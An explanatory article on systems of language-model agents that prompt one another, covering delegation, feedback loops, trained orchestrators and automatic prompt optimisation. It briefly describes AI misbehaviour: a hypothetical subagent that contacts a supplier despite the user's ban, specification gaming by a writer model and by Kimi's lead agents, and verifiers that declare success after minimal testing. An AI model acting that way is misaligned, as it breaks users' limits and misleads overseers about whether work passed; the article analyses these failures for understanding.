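# AI agents that prompt each other: how groups of language-model personae work, what they achieve, and who directs them

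## What is a system of AI agents that prompt one another?

A system of AI agents that prompt one another is a group of language models in which one model responds to text that another produced. People use such systems mostly to write software and do long research tasks, and sometimes just to see what the models will do. A person usually writes the first instruction and reads the final result, but the models may exchange many messages in between that nobody reads. *Building multi-agent systems*, a developer guide from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, defines the design as several instances of a model "with separate conversation contexts, coordinated through code". The code is an ordinary program that passes each model's output to the next.

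### Prompt, persona, agent

A language model continues the text it is given, called the *prompt*, whether a person or another model wrote it. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a unit of text, about three-quarters of an English word), the software draws one and appends it, and the process repeats until the reply is complete. The model can use only what it learned in training and what is in its *context window*, the limited amount of text it can take into account at once. It retains nothing between calls. A chatbot appears to remember the start of a conversation because the surrounding program resends the earlier messages with every new one.

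So a program assembles the context window afresh for each call, and it can put anything there, including text from another model.

The window normally opens with a *system prompt*, standing instructions that come before the conversation. A system prompt that begins "You are a strict editor" gives the model a *persona*, a role or character such as a critic, a manager or a named townsperson. In *CAMEL*, Li, Hammoud and colleagues (2023) write the resulting agent as Fᴾ, where F is a language model and P is its system prompt. In their running example, one prompt produces a Python programmer and another a stock trader. According to Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code*, a custom helper in Claude Code, the company's programming tool, is a text file with its own system prompt, tool permissions and, optionally, choice of model. Anthropic's 2025 documentation for the tool described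 such helpers as "pre-configured AI personalities", which oversells them a little.

A persona by itself can only talk. An *agent* can also act, because a program runs the language model in a loop and gives it tools. The model writes a request, such as to open a file or run a command. The program carries out the request and adds the result to the context window, and the model writes its next request. The programmer Simon Willison collected 211 definitions of "agent" from people on Twitter and eventually adopted the definition that an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal" (Willison, 2025, *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*). He considered adding that a *user* sets the goal, but left that out because in some products another model already sets it.

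People still use the word "agent" loosely. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* reserves it for systems in which the model directs its own steps, and calls a system a "workflow" if code fixes the path in advance. By that standard, many of the systems people call multi-agent are workflows, including the example below, where each participant does little more than answer when the program calls it. The literature still calls these participants agents.

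### A writer and a critic

The step that defines the subject is simple. A program takes agent A's output, places it in agent B's context window, runs B, and places B's reply in A's window. This makes a *feedback loop*, an arrangement in which what agents produce returns to them, or to other agents, as input for the next step. Li and colleagues write it out for a pair in which persona U gives instructions and persona A carries them out. If Mₜ is the record of all messages up to step t, then

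- the next instruction is Iₜ₊₁ = U(Mₜ),
- the answer to it is Sₜ₊₁ = A(Mₜ, Iₜ₊₁),
- and the program adds the pair (Iₜ₊₁, Sₜ₊₁) to the record, which becomes Mₜ₊₁.

Every term in these formulas is either a model or something a model wrote, so the formulas don't measure whether the answer is good by any standard outside the conversation.

For example, someone might need a notice of at most 20 words for a swimming pool that closes for repairs on Monday 2 March 2026 and reopens three weeks later.

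In the first round, the writer's context window holds a system prompt ("You write short public notices") and the request. The writer produces the draft "Due to essential maintenance works, please be advised that the pool will be closing its doors on Monday 2 March. We very much look forward to welcoming all our swimmers back on Monday 24 March!" The critic's window holds a different system prompt ("You are a strict editor. List the faults of the draft, or reply ACCEPT"), followed by the request and the draft. The critic replies, "Far too long, and 'please be advised that' adds nothing."

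In the second round, the writer's window contains its system prompt, the request, its first draft and the criticism, which appears where a person's message would. The writer produces a new draft: "The pool closes for repairs on Monday 2 March. We very much look forward to welcoming all our swimmers back on Monday 24 March!" The program adds this draft to the critic's window, below the first draft and the first criticism, and the critic replies: "Better. The second sentence gushes. Give the date and stop."

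In the third round, the writer has both earlier drafts and both criticisms in its context window, and it writes, "The pool closes for repairs on Monday 2 March and reopens on Monday 24 March." The critic, which has all three drafts in its own, replies ACCEPT, and the program stops.

The notice is now short and plain, but its date is wrong. Three weeks after 2 March is Monday 23 March; the 24th is a Tuesday. A critic could well have caught the error, but nothing in the loop required it to. The program prompted the critic for an opinion, and the critic gave one about style.

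Suppose an *external check* replaces the critic. This is a test, compiler, proof checker or measurement whose result does not depend on a model's opinion. Here, a few lines of code count the words and the days between the two dates. The writer starts from the same first draft. In the second round, its window holds the request, that draft and a report: "35 words, limit 20. Reopening 22 days after closing, expected 21." The writer produces "The pool closes for repairs on Monday 2 March. We look forward to seeing all our swimmers again on Monday 23 March." The report on this second draft, "22 words, limit 20", is added to the window for the third round. The writer drops "all our", which brings the notice to 20 words, and it passes.

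This time the dates are right, but the notice is still gushing because the code doesn't test for that. If the code had tested only the length and whether each weekday fits its date, the writer could have passed by changing "Monday 24 March" to "Tuesday 24 March", and the pool would have reopened a day late. This would be a small case of *specification gaming*, which means satisfying the literal measure of success while missing what was intended.

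Finally, suppose we remove both. The program returns each draft to the writer with the line "Improve this" and always stops after three rounds. In the second round, the writer's window holds the request, the first draft and that line; in the third, the second draft and the same line again. A model asked to improve a text will generally change it, but this one receives no new information about the pool or the calendar after the first request. The third version might be tighter, or it might promise a refreshed swimming experience and omit the closing date. The same applies when two personae converse and neither has to judge anything, as in the simulated town of the 2023 Generative Agents experiment.

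A loop of agents can end when an external check passes or when another model approves the output. Without either, it runs until it reaches a turn limit or exhausts its budget. Builders prefer external checks to a model's opinion. Anthropic's *Building agents with the Claude Agent SDK* ranks explicit rules first, with a report of which rule failed and why, and calls using a second model as judge "generally not a very robust method". According to Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026), a verifier told only to check that the output is good will approve whatever it receives. This advice comes from engineers' experience, without published measurements, but it carries some weight because Anthropic sells models and is advising against buying more model calls for judging.

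When no program can score the work, as with a literary translation or the tone of a letter to a customer, a critic agent with explicit criteria may be the best evaluator available. The number of rounds still needs a limit. Anthropic's *Common workflow patterns for AI agents* (2026) describes loops in which the evaluator keeps finding small faults and the generator keeps adjusting long after the quality has stopped improving.

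The categories also blur in real code. In one of Anthropic's samples, a coding agent writes a feature and a second agent runs the test suite. If the second agent reports a failure, the program adds the reported faults to the requirements and calls the first agent again, up to three attempts in all. The tests are an external check, but the program relies on the second agent's written reply to decide whether the feature passed and never checks the test results directly. The outcome therefore depends partly on that agent's judgment. Anthropic says the main weakness of such verifiers is that they run a test or two and declare success.

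### Chains, leads, peers and shared stores

The simplest arrangement of agents is a chain, in which each model works on the output of the one before. For example, one model writes an outline, the next writes a document from the outline, and a third translates the document. A program can test the text between steps and stop the chain if the text fails. There is no feedback in a chain unless a later stage can send work back.

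In many coding and research tools, a *lead agent* divides the task and writes instructions for *subagents*. Each subagent works in its own context window and, as Anthropic says of Claude Code, returns only a summary. This keeps search results and logs that the lead won't need again out of its window. But the lead also doesn't get anything the summary omits, and one subagent's findings reach another only if the lead passes them on. The hierarchy can have more levels, as in Osmani's *The Code Agent Orchestra*, which describes a parent agent that briefs two "feature leads". Each feature lead starts two or three specialists, so the parent never sees the details of the specialists' work.

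Peers in open conversation have no lead and address each other directly. CAMEL's programmer and trader talk this way, although one of them gives the orders. Osmani also describes agent teams, an experimental feature of Claude Code in which agents message one another and share a task list. Locks keep two agents from editing the same file at once.

That task list is a simple *shared store*, which is a message board, file system or code repository that several agents read and write. Agents using a store don't need to address each other, because one can leave a finding for another to come across later. If one agent stops, the rest carry on. A typical problem is an unplanned loop in which agent A writes a finding, B posts a follow-up and A responds to it, which adds to the bill without advancing the work. Anthropic's remedy is to set a stopping rule from the start, such as a time budget or a halt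 after a set number of rounds without new findings. A *swarm* is a group of many agents that work at the same time and coordinate largely among themselves.

Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) compared several multi-agent products then on the market. Grok 4 Heavy ran several instances on the same task, while Claude Research gave its instances different parts of a question. Claude Code's instances could all change the same repository, so they could interfere with each other's work.

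### Several personae, one model

The writer and the critic may well be the same model, since the example requires only two system prompts and two context windows. Anthropic's *Async Multi-Agent Orchestration with Claude*, a sample script for teams of agents, names a single model at the top and gives each agent an inbox.

This matters because a second review is less useful the more often it misses the same mistakes as the first. Suppose each of two reviewers overlooks a certain kind of mistake one time in five. If their oversights are independent, both will miss it one time in 25. If they always overlook the same instances, both will miss it one time in five, and the second review will increase confidence without catching any more mistakes. Two personae on one model fall somewhere between these cases. Different prompts and the randomness in choosing each token make their errors differ, but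 their shared parameters make some errors common to both. For example, if something in the model's training inclines the writer to count three weeks from 2 March as 24 March instead of 23 March, the critic will have the same inclination, however strict its persona.

A separate context window can remove errors that came from the earlier conversation. Anthropic advises running the final check of a piece of code in a fresh window, so that the assumptions behind the code do not affect the verdict. Neither a fresh window nor a different persona can remove errors that come from the model's parameters. A different model may, to the extent that its training differed. The date-counting code has none of the model's tendencies, though it can have bugs of its own.

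### Origins in spring 2023

The idea reached a wide public within a few weeks. Toran Bruce Richards, a developer in Edinburgh, uploaded Auto-GPT on 30 March 2023 (Kahn, 2023, *BabyAGI is taking Silicon Valley by storm. Should we be scared?*, Fortune). The program used OpenAI's GPT-4 and, according to its accompanying text, "chains together LLM 'thoughts'" to pursue whatever goal the user sets. At about the same time, Yohei Nakajima, a venture capitalist in Seattle who described himself as more an investor than a programmer, built a program that a friend named BabyAGI.

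BabyAGI, whose pared-down version was about a hundred lines of code, is still a good example of the design. The program held an objective and a list of tasks. One prompt asked the model to carry out the first task, a second gave it the result and asked for new tasks, and a third asked it to put the list in order. The cycle then repeated, with no condition for ending it. In this way, the model wrote its own next prompts. Kahn noted that Nakajima's original did not execute its responses, though other developers soon made versions that acted on the internet. The original only wrote text about each task, and it based the next tasks on that text without feedback from real actions. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni told Kahn that the most immediate risk was an accidental large bill from OpenAI.

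CAMEL, which also dates from March 2023, used two personae in place of BabyAGI's task list. A person supplied an idea and two roles, and the loop ended when the model playing the instructing persona judged that the task was done. Li and colleagues also allowed for an optional critic, either a person or another model. In their early trials, the personae swapped roles, the assistant repeated its instructions back, and some conversations looped endlessly. The researchers tried to prevent these failures mainly through the wording of the system prompts.

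## How does one AI give instructions to another?

One language model instructs another by writing its prompt. Unless the surrounding program adds more, that prompt is the only information the second model has about the job, so the quality of its work depends heavily on what the first model includes.

### Anthropic's Research system

Claude's Research feature searches the web and a user's documents, then writes a report with citations. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes the June 2025 version, which ran on models that Anthropic has since replaced.

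In one of Anthropic's examples, a user asks for all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The lead agent first plans an approach and saves the plan to a memory outside the context window, because the program cuts the window's contents once they exceed 200,000 tokens and the plan could be lost.

The lead then creates subagents, usually three to five at a time, and writes a prompt for each. Here it might give each one a share of the companies. A subagent searches, reads the results, works out what is still missing and searches again. When it finishes, it sends the lead a condensed version of its findings.

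The lead combines the findings and decides whether they are enough. If not, it creates more subagents or changes its plan. If they are enough, it passes them to a citation agent, which searches the documents for passages that support each claim. The user then receives the report.

So the lead itself decides when to end the search. The citation agent then matches claims to sources, so a claim taken from a bad source can still get a citation.

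In the 2025 version, the lead waited for every subagent in a batch to finish before it did anything else, so one slow search could hold up the entire system. The lead couldn't correct a subagent halfway through, and the subagents couldn't coordinate with each other, so each subagent's first prompt had to contain everything it would need.

### What a delegated prompt has to contain

Anthropic says a lead agent's instructions to a subagent should include an objective, an output format, guidance on which tools and sources to use, and clear boundaries for the task. Its engineers learned this from instructions that left these details out. Early lead agents wrote instructions as short as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent investigated the car industry's 2021 chip crisis, while two others both investigated 2025 supply chains. A human researcher given the same brief would probably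 have asked which shortage the client meant.

A better prompt for the first subagent might read: "Find out what caused the 2021 car chip shortage. Use company filings and the trade press. Leave out the supply chains of 2025, which another agent is covering. Return at most ten findings, each with its source."

The early leads also misjudged how much work a question needed, and sometimes created 50 subagents for a simple query. Anthropic's engineers responded by adding guidelines to the lead's prompt: one agent making 3 to 10 tool calls for a simple fact, 2 to 4 subagents making 10 to 15 calls each for a direct comparison, and more than ten subagents for complex research. Willison quotes a line from Anthropic's published prompts that instructs the lead to start with "typically" three subagents. The lead wrote each subagent's instructions, but people had largely decided how many subagents to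 create.

The agent that receives instructions also has to report back. *Lost in Delegation* (2026) examines search systems in which a lead agent, the "orchestrator", sends questions to an "executor". In one case, the orchestrator told the executor to get GDP growth figures from the World Bank's website. If a retrieval like that fails and the executor doesn't mention it, the orchestrator has no reason to look elsewhere. Orchestrators also trusted the executors' research less, even though their instructions described the executor as a specialist in factual questions. Searches that only rephrased earlier ones were more common with delegation than with a single agent. Telling executors to report failed retrievals and banning equivalent queries brought only limited gains.

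For long results, Anthropic recommends that subagents save their work to files and send the lead agent only a reference. The lead agent then doesn't have to reproduce a table or a piece of code, so it can't introduce errors by doing so.

### How a constraint gets lost

Suppose the secretary of a small charity asks an AI system, "Compare prices for 400 printed T-shirts from these six suppliers. Don't contact any of them yet, because the trustees haven't approved the order."

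The lead agent splits the job into prices, delivery times and print quality. It writes to a pricing agent: "We are at the research stage. Find the price of 400 printed cotton T-shirts from each of these six suppliers. Use their websites. Return a table." The lead has reduced the ban on contacting suppliers to a remark about the stage of the project. The two mean the same thing to the lead, which still has the original request in its context window, but the pricing agent receives only the remark.

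The pricing agent finds four of the prices. The other two suppliers quote only on request, so it creates an agent for each and writes: "Get a price for 400 printed cotton T-shirts from this supplier. The website has a quote form. Return the price per shirt and the date until which it is valid." Even the remark is now missing from the instructions.

One of these agents fills in the form with the charity's name and the secretary's telephone number. The site displays a price, and the agent returns "£4.10 per shirt, valid for 14 days". The pricing agent adds this to its table, and the lead sends the secretary a complete comparison. The secretary doesn't learn that the system has contacted a supplier until the supplier telephones.

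Every prompt in this chain has an objective, a source and an output format, and every subagent followed its prompt. A critic that compared the last agent's answer with that agent's prompt would have approved the answer. Finding the mistake required comparing the agents' actions with the secretary's original words. The lead couldn't do this because it received a price without an account of how the agent got it.

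In the formal model used in *Delegated Misalignment* (2026), an experiment on the safety of delegation, a principal agent receives a task x and writes a delegation d for a subordinate agent. The principal may forward x unchanged, or it may split up the task, omit context or rephrase the intent. The subordinate sees d but not x or the principal's reasoning, so it can refuse d but can't tell when d differs from x.

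How often would this happen? *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) offers a simple model. If each hand-over preserves the original intent with probability 1 − ε, then the share lost after k hand-overs is

1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ.

With ε = 0.03, the loss is about 6% after two hand-overs, 14.1% after five and 26.3% after ten. The 3% is an assumption. The formula also treats each hand-over as equally risky, but in the T-shirt case the lead's paraphrase weakened the rule and made it easier for the pricing agent to drop it. The formula also ignores the possibility that an agent further down could ask for the original request and recover what was missing.

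One remedy, which some systems use, is to give every agent the whole conversation so far, but that conversation may include conclusions that the parent agent has since corrected. *The Delegation Danger Band* (Hu, 2026) compared subagents that inherit the parent's full context with subagents that start fresh. Some smaller models did worse with the inherited context, acting on the outdated conclusion even when the evidence available to them supported the right answer. Copying only the user's own request into every prompt should avoid most of this problem, though it uses some extra tokens.

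The program can also restrict what the agents can do. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends that no hand-over grant wider authority than the one before it. If the secretary's lead agent has no tool for submitting forms, it can't give one to the pricing agent, so neither can submit the form, however badly the prompts paraphrase the request. The restriction works without anyone having to remember the rule, but someone has to realise at the start that the request calls for it.

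### What Anthropic measured

On Anthropic's internal research evaluation, a team with Claude Opus 4 as the lead and Claude Sonnet 4 as the subagents outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2%. This is presumably a relative gain, since a gain of 90.2 percentage points would require the single agent to have scored below 10%. Anthropic doesn't give the two scores, so the gain could be a rise from 10% to 19% or from 50% to 95%. In the example of the board members, the team found the correct answers, while the single agent searched for one thing at a time and failed.

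The team also used far more tokens. According to Anthropic's data, a single agent typically uses about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, and a multi-agent system about 15 times as many. Epoch AI calculates from these figures that the team uses 3.75 times as many tokens as the single agent.

Another of Anthropic's findings suggests that much of the gain might come from using more tokens. The company analysed results on BrowseComp, an OpenAI test in which agents look for hard-to-find facts on the web. Token use alone explained 80% of the variance in performance. Together with the number of tool calls and the choice of model, it explained 95%. Anthropic concludes that multi-agent systems work "mainly because they help spend enough tokens to solve the problem".

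This evidence is weaker than it may look. Explained variance measures correlation, and the 80% comes from BrowseComp while the 90.2% comes from the internal evaluation, so the figures don't show that tokens account for four-fifths of the team's advantage. Replacing Claude Sonnet 3.7 with Sonnet 4 also improved results more than doubling the older model's token budget did. Still, the natural comparison for a team of agents is one agent with the same budget, and the 90.2% figure doesn't show how that agent would have done (a later section covers comparisons at equal cost). Anthropic would reply that a single agent can't simply use more tokens, because its context window fills up, and that separate windows make the extra tokens useful.

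An internal test like this is good for deciding between two versions of a product. Anthropic's engineers started with about 20 queries that resembled real use, which was enough because a single change to a prompt could raise the success rate from, say, 30% to 80%. Such a test is much less informative for outsiders, who can't inspect the questions or check whether they favour work that divides easily. Anthropic says that the team of agents has the greatest advantage on questions with several independent parts, and that most coding tasks have fewer such parts.

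Anthropic used a model to grade the results, with criteria such as whether claims match their sources and whether the report covers everything the user asked for. If the question has a known answer, the grader only has to compare two answers, which is close to an external check. For an open-ended report, the score is another model's judgement, a method that Anthropic has elsewhere called not very robust. Human testers found that the agents preferred pages optimised for search engines to lower-ranked academic PDFs and personal blogs, a fault the automated tests had missed. Willison, until then a sceptic about multi-agent systems, wrote that Anthropic's account had won him over, though he was responding to its engineering detail and not to a replication of the result.

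### Two personae, prompted once

In CAMEL, by contrast, the 2023 experiment with a programmer and a stock trader, people wrote prompts only for the start of the conversation, and from then on the two personae prompted each other. Li and colleagues called this *inception prompting*.

The first of the three starting prompts told a model to make the user's idea more specific and to be "creative and imaginative". Given "Develop a trading bot for the stock market", the model described a bot that would monitor social media for comments about a stock and trade on the sentiment. The user had not mentioned social media, so this hand-over added a requirement, whereas the one in the T-shirt example lost one.

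The other two prompts nearly mirror each other, and each states both roles and the task. The trader must give one instruction at a time and must not ask questions. The programmer must begin every answer with "Solution:" and end it with "Next request", which prompts the trader to continue.

The trader told the programmer to install some software libraries, then to import them, then to set up access to Twitter. The programmer answered the third instruction with code that had placeholders for the passwords, followed by "Next request", and the trader went on to the fourth. The personae exchanged only text and had no way to find out whether the bot worked.

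The prompts include "Never flip roles!" because the programmer sometimes started giving orders, which the trader then followed. The rule about "Solution:" was meant to prevent what Li and colleagues called "flake" replies, in which the programmer promised "I will..." and did nothing. In the endless conversations, pairs repeatedly thanked each other or said goodbye, and some continued even after acknowledging the loop.

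The endless goodbyes probably happened because neither model could end the conversation. The program called each model whenever the other produced a message, and the most natural reply to a goodbye is another goodbye.

Li and colleagues therefore added stopping rules in code. The program ended the conversation if the programmer gave an instruction, if the trader gave none for three rounds, if either model reached its token limit, or after 40 messages. The 40-message limit was mainly meant to save money, because each call resends the earlier messages, so the total cost grows with the square of the conversation's length. These rules can detect that a conversation has broken down, but not that the trading bot is bad.

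The full record has an advantage over Research's condensed findings. Both personae see everything either has written, and both system prompts include the task, so its constraints remain in view throughout. Sharing the full record would quickly become impractical with many agents and long documents.

Li and colleagues showed people pairs of solutions to 100 tasks, one from CAMEL and one from a single gpt-3.5-turbo reply. People preferred CAMEL's solution in 76.3% of 453 votes and the single reply in 10.4%, and the rest were ties. CAMEL's personae also ran on gpt-3.5-turbo, but the researchers had used GPT-4, a stronger model, to summarise the personae's conversation into the solution that people saw. Some of the preference may well have been for GPT-4's writing.

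### Training a model to delegate

In CAMEL and Research, people tried to improve delegation by rewording prompts. Epoch AI argued in August 2025 that this approach wouldn't last. It compared such prompts to "let's think step by step", which people added to their questions until training made it unnecessary. It expected AI companies to train models to decide for themselves how many subagents to create and how to divide the work.

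The usual way to train a lead agent is reinforcement learning. The model attempts many tasks, a program scores each attempt, and training adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) identifies Puppeteer, a 2025 system from Tsinghua University and the OpenBMB group, as the earliest in its collection to train the lead agent this way. Puppeteer's lead learned which of several existing agents should act next. Those agents did not improve, so the lead could only make better use of the skills they already had.

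Agent Swarm is a system from Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models. Its lead agent writes both the personae and the instructions for its subagents. *Kimi K2.5* (2026), a technical report, describes the two tools the lead uses to do this. One creates a subagent and requires a name and a system prompt, and the other sends a subagent its task. Each subagent returns a single message when it has finished.

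Only the lead learns, while the subagents are frozen copies of earlier versions of the model. If the lead and the subagents all changed at once and the final answer was wrong, it would be hard to tell whether the lead had divided the task badly or a subagent had made a mistake. Freezing the subagents makes them part of the lead's environment.

For a task x and a solution y, the reward is

r(x, y) = λ₁ · r_parallel + λ₂ · r_finish + r_perf(x, y).

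The last term scores the solution, and the other two are temporary aids. The term r_parallel rewards the lead for creating subagents. Without it, the lead tends to do everything itself because it already does that well, which Moonshot calls "serial collapse". But this reward led to specification gaming, in which leads learned to create many subagents without dividing the work sensibly among them. The term r_finish counters this by rewarding subtasks that the subagents complete. λ₁ and λ₂ shrink to zero during training, so by the end only the quality of the solution counts.

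Moonshot also limits the number of *critical steps*. Training proceeds in stages t, in each of which the lead acts and may start a group of subagents that work in parallel. The count is

critical steps = Σₜ (steps by the lead in stage t + steps by the slowest subagent in stage t).

Suppose the lead takes one step to start three subagents, which need 10, 12 and 38 steps. The stage takes 1 + 38 = 39 critical steps. If the lead divides the same 60 steps evenly, the stage takes 1 + 20 = 21. Adding a fourth subagent doesn't lower the count unless it shortens the longest job. Minimizing critical steps therefore encourages an even division of the work, but it reduces only waiting time. The user pays for all 61 steps in both cases.

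The training tasks, such as searches across many independent sources, were too large for one agent to finish within its limits. Their prompts did not tell the model to work in parallel. Moonshot used fixed rules to score tasks with verifiable answers, which provided an external check during training. When someone uses the finished system, there is generally no known answer to check against, and the lead decides when to stop. A rule like the charity's "don't contact any supplier" would influence the training only if the scoring covered it.

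The published results compare Agent Swarm with a single K2.5 agent:

| Test | One agent (%) | Agent Swarm (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BrowseComp | 60.6 | 78.4 |
| BrowseComp, one agent with context management | 74.9 | 78.4 |
| WideSearch | 72.7 | 79.0 |
| Moonshot's in-house test | 41.6 | 58.3 |

In the first row, an agent that ran out of context window failed the task automatically. In the second, the program discarded the agent's history whenever the window became too full, and this crude measure cut the swarm's lead from 17.8 points to 3.5. Most of the gain on BrowseComp may therefore come from not running out of context. The largest remaining gain is on Moonshot's own test, whose tasks the company designed to reward parallel work.

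The increase in speed is more convincing. On WideSearch, which requires agents to collect many items of information, the swarm reached a given score 3 to 4.5 times faster than a single agent, and its advantage grew with the target score.

One of Moonshot's demonstrations shows what the lead's prompts look like. A user asked for a web page about 24 hours of computer-game video, stored in 32 files. The lead created 32 subagents and told each which file to analyse and where to save the result. Later it created nine more to extract short clips. One of these prompts gave the start and end times, the output file name and the complete command to run, which left the subagent almost nothing to decide. The subagent's recorded reasoning began "The user wants me to extract a 10-second video clip", although the instruction had come from the lead, not the user.

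At least some of the delegation in this demonstration was written by hand. The lead agent's reasoning cites a file of standing instructions that told it to use parallel subagents for large videos, although Kimi's announcement describes the swarm as working without any predefined subagents or workflow.

Moonshot has since enlarged the system. According to Kimi's *Agent Swarm Capabilities*, the Kimi K2.6 version can direct up to 300 subagents through 4,000 steps, compared with 100 subagents and 1,500 tool calls for K2.5. Moonshot has also reported a newer BrowseComp score of 91.2% for the later Kimi K3, according to codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*.

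Newer research systems mostly change the training signal. *E³-Orch* (2026) also trains only the lead, but it scores the cost of a run directly, along with the result and whether the lead's plans are complete enough to execute. In *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (2026), the lead writes a subgoal for each subagent and chooses its context, tools and budget. This is close to Anthropic's 2025 list, except that the model sets the budget, which Anthropic's engineers had written into the prompt.

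*Proactive Agentic Orchestration* uses feedback from the subagents as a training signal, in addition to the final reward. The final reward applies to the whole run, so it doesn't show which of ten prompts was bad, but a subagent may be able to report that its own prompt lacked something. That report is a model's opinion, though, and a lead could learn to write prompts that subagents rate highly but that contribute little to the answer. This is a good reason to keep the final reward.

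## Can AIs improve prompts by trial and error?

Language models can improve prompts by trial and error, as long as something scores the results. Anthropic's engineers did this trial and error by hand for their research system. In *automatic prompt optimisation*, a model proposes the changes and a program keeps track of the scores. A lead agent's instructions to a subagent usually apply to only one task, but an optimised prompt may be used in thousands of runs.

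### The optimisation loop

The loop needs example tasks, a way to score answers, a model that performs the tasks and a model that proposes prompts. One model can do both jobs.

1. The proposer receives a starting prompt or a few examples of the task and writes several candidate prompts.
2. The performer attempts a sample of the tasks with each candidate.
3. A scoring function grades the answers, and the program averages the grades for each candidate.
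4. The program shows the proposer the earlier candidates and their scores. Newer systems add transcripts of the attempts.
5. The proposer writes new candidates, and the program returns to step 2 until it has used up its budget.
6. The program returns the candidate with the highest average score.

The aim is to find the prompt ρ* with the highest expected score over the whole distribution of tasks T:

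ρ* = arg max over ρ of E[ f(ρ, Q, A) ], with (Q, A) drawn from T.

Here Q is a task, A is whatever the program needs to grade the performer's answer, such as the right answer, and f is the score that the performer gets on Q when it follows ρ. The loop relies on an external check if the score comes from comparing the performer's answer with a known one, but on another model's opinion if that model assigns the grade.

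No program can compute this expectation, because T includes tasks that nobody has set yet. The program instead maximises the average over the examples it has, which may differ from the expectation.

### Early systems, 2022 and 2023

*Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* (Zhou, Muresanu and colleagues, 2022) introduced Automatic Prompt Engineer (APE). APE gave InstructGPT, an OpenAI model of the time, some pairs of inputs and outputs. The prompt presented the outputs as the work of a friend who had followed an instruction, and the model had to guess the instruction. APE then kept the guess that led to the most correct answers. On 24 small tasks, such as forming plurals and finding rhymes, its instructions worked as well as or better than human-written ones.

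APE could write variations on its best prompts and score those too, but the quality levelled off after about three rounds, so Zhou and colleagues left this step out by default.

OPRO, a system from Google DeepMind, let the proposer build on its earlier attempts. In *Large Language Models as Optimizers*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) gave it three example problems and the 20 best instructions so far, sorted from worst to best with their scores, and asked for an instruction that would score higher. The performer, Google's PaLM 2-L, got 60.8% of grade-school word problems right with the starting instruction, "Let's solve the problem", and 80.2% with the best instruction OPRO found, "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step".

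The improvement seems to have come from including scores in the proposer's prompt. When the proposer wrote 50 instructions at once, none of them beat the starting instruction. By the fifth step of the loop, after about 40 instructions, OPRO had found one that scored 76.3%.

*Promptbreeder* (Fernando, Banarse and colleagues, 2023), also from Google DeepMind, used an evolutionary algorithm. A program picked two prompts at random, compared their scores, and replaced the lower-scoring one with an altered copy of the other. To alter a prompt P, a model followed a "mutation prompt" M, so that P′ = LLM(M + P). The model also revised the mutation prompts, following a further prompt H, so that M′ = LLM(H + M). The measure of success was always correct answers to training questions. The best prompt for the same word problems, the single word "SOLUTION", scored 83.9%.

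### GEPA: reading the transcripts

OPRO showed its proposer an instruction's score, such as 61, but not the reasons for it. Yang and colleagues tried adding problems that earlier instructions had failed on, and the results hardly changed. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) gives its proposer much more information.

GEPA picks a prompt from its pool and runs it on a small batch of tasks, recording the model's reasoning, its tool calls and the tools' outputs. The scoring function returns a score and a written explanation, such as a compiler's error message or a list of requirements the answer missed. A model then reads the prompt, the transcripts and this feedback, works out what went wrong, and rewrites the prompt. If the new version scores higher on the same batch, GEPA adds it to the pool and scores it on a larger validation set.

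One of the test systems answers questions that require more than one document. It searches with the user's question, summarises the results, and has a model write a second search query. The starting prompt for writing that query was "Given the fields question, summary_1, produce the fields query." GEPA replaced it with about a page of instructions to look for what the first search missed and to avoid rephrasing the question. For example, if the summary gives the population of a small parish but the question is about the wider region, the model should search for the region. The new prompt also includes a sample query about the population of Madeira in 2011, presumably left over from a training question. With GPT-4.1 Mini, the system's score on this task, HotpotQA, rose from 38 to 69 after optimisation.

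Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, on a small open model, Qwen3 8B. GRPO learns only from the numerical score of each *rollout*, or attempt at a task.

| Task | Before | GRPO, 24,000 rollouts | GEPA | GEPA's rollouts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HotpotQA (questions across documents) | 42.33 | 43.33 | 62.33 | 6,871 |
| HoVer (checking claims against documents) | 35.33 | 38.67 | 52.33 | 7,051 |
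| IFBench (following precise instructions) | 36.90 | 35.88 | 38.61 | 3,593 |
| PUPA (delegating without leaking private details) | 80.82 | 86.66 | 91.85 | 2,426 |
| AIME-2025 (competition mathematics) | 27.33 | 38.00 | 32.00 | 1,839 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.70 | 51.26 | 51.95 | 1,839 |

GEPA's average is about six points higher than GRPO's, with roughly a sixth of the rollouts. The "35x fewer" in the paper's abstract is the best case, IFBench, where GEPA found its final prompt after 678 rollouts. Nearly all of the advantage comes from the two tasks that involve searching for documents. On the other four, GEPA leads by an average of less than one point, and on competition mathematics it loses by six. This may not be a general rule, but the pattern makes sense, because a model can learn what a second search is for from a written instruction, but no instruction will make it much better at algebra.

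The comparison is stronger evidence for GEPA at small budgets than for the general claim that prompts beat training. Agrawal and colleagues say that published GRPO experiments often use up to hundreds of thousands of rollouts. They also trained only a small set of added parameters in the main comparison, though they got a similar result when they trained the whole model.

GEPA picks the next prompt to rewrite at random from those with the top score on at least one validation task, favouring prompts that lead on more tasks. A search that always rewrites the best prompt tends to get stuck on one idea. On four of the tasks, GEPA's method raised the average score by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 for always rewriting the best prompt.

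### Rewriting the code around the model

A prompt only partly determines an agent's behaviour. The surrounding code, or *harness*, controls what goes into the context window, what the agent remembers, which tools it has and when it checks its work. Several systems from 2026 optimise the harness as well.

The best known is *Meta-Harness* (2026). Its proposer is a coding agent that reads the source code, transcripts and scores of earlier harnesses and writes new ones, while the performer's parameters stay fixed. According to *Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* (2026), Meta-Harness found a harness for classifying text that was more accurate than several established methods and used fewer tokens of context. Others concentrate on one part of the harness, such as tools in *AT-AT* (2026). The objective is the same as before, except that a whole program replaces ρ.

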